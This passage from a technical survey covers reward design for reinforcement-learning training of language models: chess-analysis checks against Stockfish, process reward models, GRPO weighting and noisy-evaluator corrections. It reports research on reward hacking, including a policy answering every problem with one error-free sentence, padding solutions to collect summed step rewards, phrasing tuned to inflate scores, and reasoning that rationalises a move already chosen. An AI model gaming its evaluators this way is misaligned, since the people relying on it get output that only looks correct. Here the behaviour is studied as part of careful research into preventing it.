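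The reward also trades move quality against claim quality, so training can favour a response with a worse move. For example, a response whose move has a winning chance of 0.70 and whose claims score 0.60 gets a higher reward than one with a winning chance of 0.90 and claims that score 0.30. The checks did not lower accuracy in practice, but part of each update went into improving claims that may not have been needed to choose the move.

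### Agreement with an engine is not soundness

A claim earns credit for agreeing with Stockfish, so a model trained on this reward also learns Stockfish's mistakes. Suppose the engine overrates a move by half a pawn in a level position, which overstates the winning chance by 4.6 percentage points. A model that states the true winning chance earns 0.55 for the claim, while one that repeats the engine's error earns 1. The tolerance hardly helps, because a claim gets full credit only if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure, or about one centipawn in a level position.

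The test would not expose most of these errors, because its scores also came from Stockfish, at depth 30 instead of 25. In endgames with few pieces, a designer could check the claims against tablebases to find out how much of the measured improvement is real.

The check on continuations also creates false negatives. Several lines of play can be equally good, but only the one that Stockfish ranks first earns credit. If the model's first reply differs from Stockfish's, the rest of the model's line earns nothing, however good its moves are.

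A more basic problem is that a reader can't see from the analysis why the move wins, even if the model's estimate of the winning chance is accurate. Stockfish calculates its estimate by searching a great many positions, while the language model writes a similar figure after one short line of play that could not justify it. An accurate figure does mean the model has learned to estimate well, which is useful. Even agreement between the model's claims and its chosen move guarantees little, since the models that had learned only the template were 96% to 98% consistent and found the best move about 21% of the time.

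Kim and colleagues also asked language-model judges to compare analyses from models of equal accuracy. The judges gave 3.4 and 3.3 out of 5 to models trained with the checks, and 2.6 and 2.3 to models trained only on the move, without the template. But the judges had instructions to prefer specific lines and figures and, for some ratings, to ignore whether the figures were accurate. The template supplies such figures, so it may account for much of the difference.

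### Reasoning that does not determine the move

A model can state an accurate judgement and still not use it to choose a move. To test for this, Kim and colleagues altered the reasoning and let the model finish. Changing the order of the claimed winning chances changed the final move in 93.6% of positions for the model trained with the checks, and in 41.5% for the model trained only on the move. Replacing the move named in the conclusion changed the answer in 83.6% of positions for the first model and 57.8% for the second.

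This is good evidence that the final answer depends on the numbers, but it doesn't show where the numbers come from. The consistency reward trains the model to play whichever move has the highest number, but the model could satisfy it by settling on a move first and then giving that move the highest number. In the sample analysis, the move that comes first also wins the comparison. If this is the usual order in the training examples, the model may have made its choice before it wrote any judgement. A stricter test would be to alter an earlier claim, such as the continuation, and check whether the winning chance changes.

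In the same appendix, when the prompt allowed reasoning in any form, the model trained with the checks lost 4.8 points of accuracy and the model trained without them lost 4.1, although the first remained slightly more accurate. These figures suggest that the checks did not make accuracy less sensitive to changes in the prompt, although the appendix says they did.

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, studied unfaithful reasoning, meaning reasoning that doesn't fit the chosen move. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chess data and then trained it by reinforcement learning on four tasks, such as choosing a move and listing a piece's legal moves. The rewards covered only the answers. They fine-tuned one version mainly to name the best move at once, without reasoning, and another mainly to write out the best line for four to six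 half-moves and estimate how much it would gain. They fine-tuned a third on both sets of data in turn.

The language model gpt-oss-120b rated 400 responses from each version on how effective, efficient and faithful their reasoning was. The arrows show the change during reinforcement learning.

| Main fine-tuning data | Average rank of legal moves played (0 worst, 1 best) | Legal moves among those that the reasoning mentions | Reasoning quality out of 10 |
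|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves | 0.62 → 0.82 | 48% → 83% | 5.0 → 2.2 |
| Best lines | 0.60 → 0.75 | 48% → 88% | 4.9 → 5.1 |
| Best moves, then best lines | 0.58 → 0.83 | 47% → 90% | 5.1 → 4.8 |

The version that had learned single moves came to play well, but its reasoning increasingly failed to match the moves it chose. In one response it considers moving the king to f2 and activating the rooks, then plays a pawn from b2 to b3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that this version could already pick a strong move without written reasoning and was rationalising a decision it had made. Writing out whole lines of play may have taught the other versions how positions develop, which would make their written analysis more useful.

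During training, the first version's reasoning became more factual, mentioning a much higher proportion of legal moves, but less faithful, losing its connection with the move the model chose. A reward for claims that agree with the rules would therefore have increased despite this loss, which is a good argument for checking consistency separately.

The advantage of training on lines is less certain than these figures suggest. In experiments with a quarter of the fine-tuning data, reasoning quality also fell for the versions trained on lines, from 4.2 to 2.4 with lines alone and from 4.7 to 3.1 with a mixture. All the experiments used the same base model. The judge's faithfulness ratings correlated at 0.68 and 0.43 with those of two of the researchers, and agreement was weaker for the other qualities.

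The template in Kim and colleagues' study also contained lines of play and evaluations, but the models stopped using or stating the winning chances once training rewarded only the move. Good examples before reinforcement learning don't seem to be enough to keep the reasoning connected to the answer.

### When a network scores the steps

In most tasks a program can't extract every claim and look up the correct value, so designers often use a process reward model to score each step. This network's score depends on the text as a whole, so training can push the policy toward wording that scores higher than it should.

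Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Under Attack* by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, using only rewards from a process reward model. With a Skywork model, which estimates the chance of success after each step, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

Rewording the trained model's solutions to new problems, without changing the mathematics, lowered the network's average score for them from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model had scored 0.246, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, came from the wording. Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the scores from a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that the trained model had learned phrasings that the network favours.

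The other 57% of the gain was hardly progress either, because so few answers were right. The problems were probably too hard for such a small model, so there were almost no correct solutions to reinforce. A stronger model might have learned some mathematics along with the style.

A second process reward model, from the Qwen family, looks for errors, and a solution's score is the score of its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the policy was answering every problem with a single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so it received the maximum score. This evaluator had looked robust before training, when Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They raised the smaller Skywork model's scores from 0.24 to 0.95 but could not raise the Qwen model's scores at all.

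Adding up step scores can reward a model for padding its solutions, even if each score is reasonable. Standard reinforcement learning credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. If every harmless step scores 0.9, a sound three-step solution totals 2.7, and the same solution with ten added restatements totals 11.7.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, describe a training example with three introductory steps followed by six steps of an incorrect solution. The summed rewards were 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the introductory steps and negative for all the others. Training on these sums encourages the model to write introductions and discourages it from attempting the solution. The models learned to think about problems without solving them.

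Their remedy is to credit each step with the lowest score from that point on, and to give no credit to steps after the worst one. In the example with ten restatements, the long and short solutions then both earn 0.9. In practice they use a smooth approximation. In the printed case, it lowered the probability of all nine steps, and that of the first incorrect step most. Across three Qwen models, training with sums collapsed almost at once, while training with the minimum did about as well as rewards from an answer key in only 30% as many training steps.

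Taking the minimum removes the incentive to add steps but creates one to leave them out, since a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances to contain a bad one. The single empty sentence in the AIME experiment is an extreme case. Cheng and colleagues also saw models shrink their solutions to one step or none, and they changed how they calculated the group's baseline to prevent it. Adding a 10% share of answer-key rewards reduced the gaming further and produced their best model, which averaged 53.3% on five sets of mathematics problems. However, rewarding some long, repetitive responses because their answers matched the key caused training to collapse within five updates.

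Other experiments with learned judges have had similar results. Gupta and Joshi list a case in which training on a process reward model's score for the whole response cut a small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.1% to 31.2%. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes video-editing agents given process rewards for habits such as inspecting the picture and reflecting. After 30 updates, the process reward was still rising while the reward for the finished edit fell, possibly because the agents used too many of their limited turns on those habits. Phasing out the process reward between updates 20 and 30 avoided the decline.

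In chess, Kim and colleagues replaced their seven checks with ratings from a language model, GPT-4o-mini. The resulting policy wrote in a hesitant, thinking-aloud style, which GPT-4o-mini may have mistaken for carefulness. Two other judges rated its analyses 2.2 and 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.4 and 3.5 for the policy trained with the checks. Training with the ratings also took about 25% longer.

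The seven checks leave less room for these tricks, because the credit for a claimed capture doesn't depend on its wording and an omitted claim earns nothing. Padding is harder to rule out, since the model might add moves to collect easy credit for captures and checks on the king. With the seven checks, the Llama model discussed an average of 4.9 different moves per position, up from 2.6, although the template has only three. The share of the engine's top moves that it covered rose slightly faster, from 23% to 51%, so the extra moves were about as relevant as the rest.

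## Weighting several imperfect rewards

Several of the rewards described so far, such as ChessArena's, are weighted sums. The weights are meant to set how much each component counts, but GRPO changes these proportions by comparing the totals within each group.

### How normalization changes the weights

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a component affects training only through the differences it creates between responses. For component k, the typical size of those differences is w_k × σ_k, where w_k is its weight and σ_k is the standard deviation of its scores within the group. This product is the component's effective weight, and it is zero when all the responses score the same on that component.

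Suppose a reward weights the chosen move's winning chance at 0.8 and a judge's rating of the explanation at 0.2. Suppose also that four explanations are equally good, so the differences in their ratings are noise.

| Response | Winning chance | Judge's rating | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
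| 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.52 | −1.39 |

The standard deviation is 0.05 for the winning chances and 0.30 for the ratings, so the effective weights are 0.04 and 0.06, a ratio of 40 to 60 instead of the intended 80 to 20. Training discourages the second response, which has one of the better moves, and encourages the third, which has one of the worse ones. *MO-GRPO* (2025) identifies this bias towards high-variance rewards and argues that it makes reward hacking more likely.

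Omitting GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't restore the intended ratio between reward components, because the division scales them all equally. Omitting it does change how much each group counts relative to the others. *Plan-R1* (2025), a study of trajectory planning, describes the division as a hidden weight of 1/σ on each group, which can distort the priorities a designer sets through the size of the rewards. For example, as noted earlier, the division can turn a format bonus of 0.1 into a full-sized update.

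### Normalizing each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) normalizes each component within the group before weighting and adding them. It then normalizes the sums across the whole batch, so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards. In the example, both components become +1 or −1, and the weighted sums are 1.0, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.0 before the batch step. Both of the better moves now have positive advantages, and the components are weighted 80 to 20 as intended.

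They tested the method on a task in which a model calls external tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. These are averages over five runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct:

| Training method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| Separate normalization | 32.8% | 80.7% |

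The 0% probably comes from the different ranges. Two responses can differ by 6 points in correctness but only 1 in format, so without the division, groups that differ only in format produce small updates. *LightningRL* (2026), which also normalizes rewards separately, reports noisier training, slower convergence and a lower peak without this step.

One argument for normalizing each reward separately is that adding the rewards before normalizing loses information. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that two responses with the same total then get the same advantage, even if one is strong where the other is weak. Liu, Dong and colleagues therefore count how many distinct advantage values each method can produce. This measure is doubtful when the rewards are imperfect, because noise also produces distinct values.

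Separate normalization can also magnify noise. Suppose the four moves are equally good, and the engine's estimates of 0.51, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50 differ only by chance. The ratings are the same as before but now reflect real differences between the explanations. With ordinary GRPO, the advantages are 1.06, −0.93, 0.93 and −1.06, which mostly follow the ratings. With separate normalization, the weighted sums are again 1.0, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.0. Training therefore encourages the second response despite its poor explanation, because of a chance difference of 0.01 in the engine's estimates.

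The published results don't show how often this happens, because the rewards in *GDPO* came from reference answers, length limits and program tests, which are probably much less noisy than a short search. One precaution would be to divide each component by the larger of its standard deviation and the evaluator's typical error. If the engine's typical error is 3 percentage points, it would then contribute about 0.13 instead of 0.8 to the weighted sums in this example.

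Even with the right effective weights, training may improve an easy reward at the expense of a harder one. Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded DeepSeek-R1-7B for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. A smaller model earned nearly the maximum reward for length within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward fell.

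### Too much weight on a useful reward

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested different weights on a search-based reward. They divided each solution to a math problem into six segments, ran rollouts from the five cuts between them, and credited each segment with the change in the estimated chance of reaching the right answer. They normalized this credit before adding it to the usual advantage, so its weight didn't depend on the original spread of the scores.

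With the rollout reward weighted at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct finished within 3 points of the accuracy it reached with answer rewards alone. A weight of 5 lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. Even during the failing runs, the rollout reward pointed in nearly the same direction as a separate estimate of how to improve accuracy, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97. Too much weight can therefore make a reward harmful even when it points in the right direction. However, the estimate also came from rollouts, so it could share some of the reward's errors.

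Rollouts also use compute that could go toward more training. In another set of runs, the rollout reward led by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. But with four rollouts per cut, the rollouts took 91% of all generated tokens. With a fixed token budget, the model trained on the rollout reward made 50 updates instead of 584 and finished 14.3 points behind. When both methods had the same training time, the gap was 7.8 points.

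### Giving more weight to weaker skills

The weights can also change during training. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim and colleagues give more weight to the kinds of claim on which the model scores worst. After each step, they update a running average μ_k of the model's score on each kind of claim:

μ_k ← (1 − α) × μ_k + α × (average score in the batch)

The running averages start at 0.5, and α is 0.128. If a running average is 0.50 and the next batch scores 0.60, the new average is 0.513. The gap between μ_k and a full score of 1 is called the headroom, and it determines the weight:

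w_k = exp((1 − μ_k) / T) / Σ_j exp((1 − μ_j) / T)

A lower temperature T concentrates the weight on the components with the most headroom. Kim and colleagues then raise any weight below 0.05 to 0.05 and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

For example, running averages of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50 leave headrooms of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50. At a temperature of 0.2, the exponentials are 1.28, 1.65 and 12.18, which give weights of about 0.08, 0.11 and 0.81. At a temperature of 1.0, the weights are much closer together, at 0.28, 0.29 and 0.43.

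The paper lists a temperature of 1.0, but its plotted weights don't fit that value. The weight for recognizing a check on the king falls to 0.05 within 20 steps, while the weight for predicting the continuation eventually reaches 0.24. With seven components and a temperature of 1.0, the formula cannot give any component a weight below about 0.058, so the plotted run probably used a lower temperature.

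Kim and colleagues compared adaptive weights with fixed ones. For models first trained on 1 million chess positions, the average error in claimed winning chances was 18.66 points with adaptive weights and 21.97 with fixed weights. With adaptive weights, 40% of continuation moves matched Stockfish's, compared with 38% with fixed weights. The gains were modest for models first trained on only 10,000 positions. They suggest that extra weight on a hard claim helps little if the model has learned too little chess to improve.

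Fixed weights that favoured winning chances and continuations from the start might have worked just as well, so the comparison doesn't show that the weights had to adapt. A designer could test this by fixing the weights at the adaptive run's averages in a new run.

### When a low score is the evaluator's fault

The adaptive rule treats any shortfall from a perfect score as room for improvement. Suppose a model has learned to make two kinds of claim without error, and a separate evaluator scores each kind. One evaluator is accurate, and the other rejects 30% of correct claims at random. The running averages settle at 1.00 and 0.70, and at a temperature of 0.2 the weights become 0.18 and 0.82. Most of the weight goes to a kind of claim on which the model cannot improve. Normalization makes this worse because the accurate evaluator's scores no longer vary within the group, so all the variation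 comes from the other evaluator's mistakes.

Kim and colleagues did not test this claim, which is an inference from the formula. Their continuation component, which had the largest weight and very low scores, may be an example. Its scores are low partly because the task is hard and partly because equally good lines earn no credit, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much each cause contributes.

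False positives have the opposite effect. If the model learns to trigger them, its score on that component rises towards 1 and the rule cuts the component's weight. This could limit the damage from an exploit, but only after the model has learned it.

An experiment could use claims about checks on the king, which the models learn quickly. The evaluator would reject 30% of the correct ones at random in two runs, one with adaptive weights and one with fixed weights. An undamaged evaluator would then score all the claims. If the inference is right, the damaged component should keep a high weight in the adaptive run, and the model should improve less on the other claims than it does with fixed weights.

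A possible remedy is to measure headroom from the highest score the evaluator gives to correct claims, instead of from 1. If the evaluator wrongly rejects 30% of correct claims, that ceiling is 0.70, so a model that has mastered the claim would have no headroom.

### Weighting by reliability

When several evaluators estimate the same quantity, a designer can instead give more weight to the more accurate ones. If s_k is the standard deviation of evaluator k's error, the inverse-variance formula gives the weights

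w_k = (1 / s_k²) / Σ_j (1 / s_j²)

Suppose two engines estimate a move's winning chance with typical errors of 3 and 6 percentage points. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate has a typical error of 2.7 points. With equal weights, the error would be 3.4 points, worse than using the better engine alone.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent, average to zero and have known variances. If the two engines' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give an error of 3.2 points, and the best choice would be to ignore the weaker engine. Engines that learned from similar data probably share errors. Gupta and Joshi report that language-model judges do too, citing a finding that nine of them count for about as much as two independent judges.

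The formula also ignores bias. Suppose a network has a random error of 1 point but overrates unsound sacrifices by 20 points, while an unbiased engine has a random error of 3 points. The network gets a weight of 0.9, and the combined score overrates these sacrifices by 18 points. Equal weights would reduce this to 10. Scoring the same moves repeatedly would not reveal the bias, because the network gives the same answer every time and so appears to have no error. Detecting it requires a more trustworthy measure, such as an endgame tablebase.

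Inverse-variance weighting isn't suitable for rewards that measure different things. A program can check format almost perfectly, but that doesn't make format more important than good moves. Comparing it with the headroom rule is still useful, because a rule based on reliability would give less weight to an evaluator that often rejects correct claims, while the headroom rule would give it more.

For pass-or-fail evaluators that err independently and equally often in both directions, the corresponding weight is the logarithm of the odds of being right. It is 2.20 for an evaluator that is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one that is right 60% of the time, so one evaluator of the first kind outvotes five of the second. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) considers several ways to learn such weights. One uses labelled examples, and another also uses the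 verifiers' votes on unlabelled ones. The second method must assume that every verifier does better than chance.

### Adding a reward or gating it

A designer can also use one reward to decide whether another counts, which is called gating. The puzzle generator's reward worked roughly this way, since a position had to pass both of the engine's tests to earn any reward. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried gating after they found that changing the weight on length had little effect. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, accuracy on AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with separate normalization. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, but that share now changed steadily as the weight changed.

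With this kind of gate, a wrong answer that the correctness check accepts can earn the length reward as well.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a gate to limit the influence of a process reward model. If a group has both right and wrong responses, training uses only the answer check. If all the responses are right, there is no update. The process reward model is used only when all the responses are wrong, which was initially the case for 45.6% of the training problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each step then gets the sum of its own score and those of all later steps, normalized across all the steps in the group.

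The table shows accuracy after training on the MATH problems:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| Process model's score for the whole response | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| The same score, used only when every response fails | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |
| Process model's step scores, without the gate | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% |
| Step scores with the gate (VeriGate) | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

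The second row shows the GSM8K collapse mentioned in the previous section. Adding the gate prevented it, even when the process model still gave a single score for the whole response, so most of the protection came from the gate. Scoring individual steps added a little more protection.

The collapse may depend on the training conditions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the process model's score as its only reward reached 92.0% on GSM8K, almost matching the 92.3% it reached with the answer check. The small model also scored much higher (64.5%) when it trained with the process model's score on only 2,969 hard problems.

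Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20% for the small model over training on the answer check. This figure averages the relative gains on six tests. The largest gain is on AMC, which appears to have only 83 problems, judging by its percentages. Average accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, from 24.8% to 27.8%. A variant of GRPO without a process model scored 44.4% on MATH-500, higher than VeriGate.

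They also tried adding the two rewards on every problem and found no consistent benefit from giving the answer check more weight. This may not be a fair test of adding rewards, because they added the answer reward at every step. If they then summed the rewards from later steps, as in the main method, the totals would again favour padded solutions.

The gate relies on the process model for the hardest problems, where the model's scores match correctness least well. When every response is wrong, normalization still produces a full-sized update towards whichever steps the process model scores highest. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or scaling all the scores in a group equally doesn't affect the update, but this doesn't protect against a trick that raises the scores of only some responses.

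On hard problems, the gated model seemed to exploit the process model less. Its average score from that process model was 0.20, compared with 0.51 for the model trained on the process model alone. A different process model scored the gated model higher, at 0.14 compared with 0.03. But both trained models answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly, so the evidence for better reasoning depends on the second process model, which is also a learned evaluator.

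A search can also control the gate. *JURY-RL* (2026) takes the most common answer among the model's responses and accepts it only if it passes a proof check in Lean. Checking the second and third most common answers as well took more computation without improving accuracy.

### Soft weights and hard filters

An unreliable evaluator can still help if other evidence can outweigh it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich et al., 2026) trains models on mathematics problems without an answer key. The model answers each problem 64 times, and the most common answer serves as the key. Because that answer can be wrong, a second language model turns each solution into a short Python program, runs it and checks whether the result matches the solution's answer. Solutions that pass get extra votes. The check uses calculation rather than search.

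Only 25% to 39% of the solutions that passed were right, but the other reported figures imply that only about 12% to 21% of all solutions were right, so passing roughly doubled the chance that a solution was right. The reported figures also imply a Youden's index of about 0.2 to 0.4, well above the zero that an uninformative test would score.

Giving verified solutions extra votes can overturn a narrow majority without letting a few bad checks overturn a large one. Suppose each verified solution counts as five votes and every other solution as one. If 12 solutions give the right answer and 18 share a wrong one, and the check passes 6 of the right solutions and 3 of the wrong ones, the right answer wins by 36 votes to 30. If 20 solutions give the right answer and 10 share a wrong one, but the check passes only 1 right solution and 2 wrong ones, the right answer still wins, by 24 votes to 18.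 A hard filter, which counts only verified solutions, would choose the wrong answer in the second case, by 2 to 1.

In the experiments, five votes per verified solution raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.8% to 20.8% on the 2024 AIME and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. The number of votes mattered little, as two votes came within 0.4 points of five. Liao and colleagues found that only hard filtering reduced performance. The AIME has just 30 problems, so the five-point gain amounts to one or two more problems solved. However, weighted voting beat simple majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test.

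The check still has to be somewhat informative. When a model with 0.5 billion parameters and very little coding ability did the checking, the chosen answers were less stable than those chosen by a simple majority vote.

Filtering seems to matter less when a model only imitates its training examples. *SERA* (2026) fine-tuned software-repair models on strictly checked, loosely checked and unchecked examples and found no statistically significant difference between the resulting models. In reinforcement learning, however, an accepted mistake can become more common with each update.

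## Correcting for an imperfect evaluator

The right correction for an evaluator's errors depends on the kind of error. A designer who knows how often an evaluator errs can adjust the rewards to be right on average, and scoring a response several times can reduce noise. Neither method removes a mistake the evaluator makes every time it scores a certain kind of response.

### Subtracting a known error rate

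Suppose the errors are random and the designer knows both error rates. The average measured reward is FPR for a wrong response and J higher for a right one, or FPR + J × true reward. Solving for the true reward gives the backward correction:

corrected reward = (measured reward − FPR) / J

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the corrected reward is 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.286 for a pass and −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.143 for a fail. A right response passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. A wrong response passes 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. The corrected reward is therefore unbiased, because its average equals the true reward.

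A single corrected reward can still be far from the true reward. For a right response, its standard deviation is √(FNR × (1 − FNR)) / J, or 0.57 in this example. With 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, J is only 0.1, so the corrected reward is 6 for a pass and −4 for a fail, and the standard deviation is 5. Averaging would then take about 77 times as many responses to reach the same precision as before.

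Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted the idea from methods for training on mislabelled data. For rewards with more than two levels, they replaced the two error rates with a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each measured reward for each true reward. A designer can sort continuous rewards into bins, but narrower bins leave more probabilities to estimate. For the 128 bins of the network that imitates Stockfish, the matrix would have 16,384 entries. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to measured rewards that stay continuous. An engine's errors also differ between positions with the same winning chance, and a matrix based only on scores would average over those differences.

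### Why GRPO cancels the correction

The backward correction has no effect in standard GRPO. If the measured rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the corrected rewards are 1.286, 1.286, −0.143 and −0.143. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1 for both sets.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, avoid this by subtracting the average reward of the other responses from the corrected reward and dividing by a scale that does not depend on the current group. *Noise-corrected GRPO* still divides by the group's standard deviation, but estimates what it would be with true rewards by subtracting the variance that the noise adds.

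Without the division, the backward correction just multiplies every advantage by 1/J. Egashira and colleagues describe such a correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. The correction also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, which matters because random errors lower the final accuracy of training with a KL penalty. A designer who doesn't know the error rates might get much of the benefit by tuning the learning rate and the KL penalty.

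*Noise-corrected GRPO* used two reward models to train small language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It set aside 20% of the training problems to estimate the reward models' error rates. Without the division, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points. The largest gain, from 52.5% to 59.2%, came with a reward model that rejected 39% of right answers. On programming problems, with another reward model, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

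Some of these gains may have little to do with removing noise. With artificial errors of 10% and 20%, one Llama model reached 71.0% with the correction, compared with 65.7% when trained on clean rewards. Recovering the clean rewards could not explain the higher score, which could instead come from a better learning rate or a weaker penalty.

The paper also reports GRPO runs that corrected the rewards but left the standard deviation unadjusted. This correction should not change training, but accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. If these differences come from chance, many of the reported gains are no larger than the variation between runs.

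The estimated error rates are also uncertain. The researchers created wrong answers by altering numbers in correct ones, and a reward model may detect these changes more or less often than it detects the policy's own mistakes.

### A correction that needs only the false-negative rate

Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which replaces each response's advantage with a weight of FNR if the response passes and FNR − 1 if it fails. With 20% false negatives, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8, so a correct response averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the evaluator passes 10% of wrong responses, a wrong response averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J.

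On average, training therefore lowers the probability of wrong responses and does not directly change that of right ones. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, right responses become more likely. The expected update has the same direction as one with true rewards, and J affects only its size. The designer doesn't need to know the false-positive rate, and a small J does not produce huge weights.

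To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck a random 10% of rejected answers. For example, if the original checker passes 600 answers and the second model overturns 6 rejections in the 10% sample, there are probably about 60 false negatives in all. The estimated rate is 60 / 660, or 9%. This assumes that the second model is right and that the original checker passes almost no wrong answers.

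The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. In the "appeals" runs, the second opinions changed the rewards of the sampled answers.

| Model | Original checker | With appeals | With appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
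| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points over the original checker. With eight attempts at each problem, two models did better with the correction and two did slightly worse.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from knowing the error rate. The forward weight is the measured reward minus a constant, and subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the expected update. It does matter when every response in a group gets the same reward. GRPO ignores these groups, while the forward correction pushes all the responses down if they failed and up if they passed. Cai and colleagues also trained with wrong estimates, from 10% to 30% when the true rate was 20%, and accuracy hardly changed. Setting the estimate to zero would help show whether the error rate matters.

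### Errors that depend on the response

Both corrections assume the errors are random. The earlier engine passes every winning move and every unsound sacrifice, with a false-positive rate of 10% and a J of 0.9. The backward correction makes a pass worth (1 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 1, so an unsound sacrifice still earns as much as a winning move. The average error rate doesn't show which losing moves the engine passes.

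Cai and colleagues tested a milder violation, with a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 5% or 45%, depending on the answer's format. Uncorrected training lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. J was at least 0.35 for every format, so the uncorrected model should have improved slowly instead of getting worse. Part of the difference may again come from how the methods compare responses within a group.

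Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed when wrong answer keys were built from a model's own mistakes, even when the correction used the true error rates. They also found no study that tested either correction against false positives that a model could learn to trigger.

### How often to score each response

When the score itself fluctuates, a designer can score each response several times and use the average. But the computing time for extra scores could instead pay for more responses. Suppose generating a response costs c_g and scoring it once costs c_e. Repeated scores of one response have a standard deviation of s_e, and true rewards vary between responses with a standard deviation of s_r. With m scores per response, a budget B pays for B / (c_g + m × c_e) responses, and their average reward has variance

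(s_r² + s_e² / m) × (c_g + m × c_e) / B

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on m, one proportional to s_r² × c_e × m and the other to s_e² × c_g / m. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = (s_e / s_r) × √(c_g / c_e)

If the two standard deviations are equal and generating a response takes 16 times as much compute as scoring it once, it is best to score each response four times. Compared with scoring once, the same compute budget covers 15% fewer responses, but the variance of the average reward is 26% lower. The calculation uses the precision of the average reward as a stand-in for the precision of the training update.

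The best number of scores per move depends on how much the moves' winning chances vary within a group. With the same cost ratio and a scoring error of 3 percentage points, the formula gives 0.6 if the chances vary by 20 points, so one score is enough, but 12 if they vary by 1 point. A designer could score every move once and repeat the search only for groups with close scores, where GRPO's division magnifies the noise most.

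Rollouts take a lot of compute because each one continues the solution to the end. Suppose a rollout takes half as much compute as a response, and the standard deviation is 0.5 for a single rollout and 0.25 for true step values. The best number of rollouts is then about three, and using eight instead would raise the variance by 29% for the same total compute. This may help explain why rollout rewards did so poorly under a fixed token budget in the earlier weighting experiments.

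Repeating a search is useless if the engine returns the same score every time, as it usually does when it runs on one processor thread to a fixed depth. The repeats need different random seeds, depths or engines, and even then their errors will be correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the best number of repeats in the first example drops from four to two, and the reduction in variance drops from 26% to 7%. Repeating also can't remove a mistake that all the searches share, so one deeper search may be a better use of the time if the main danger is a loss just beyond the search horizon.

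### A second opinion on rejected answers

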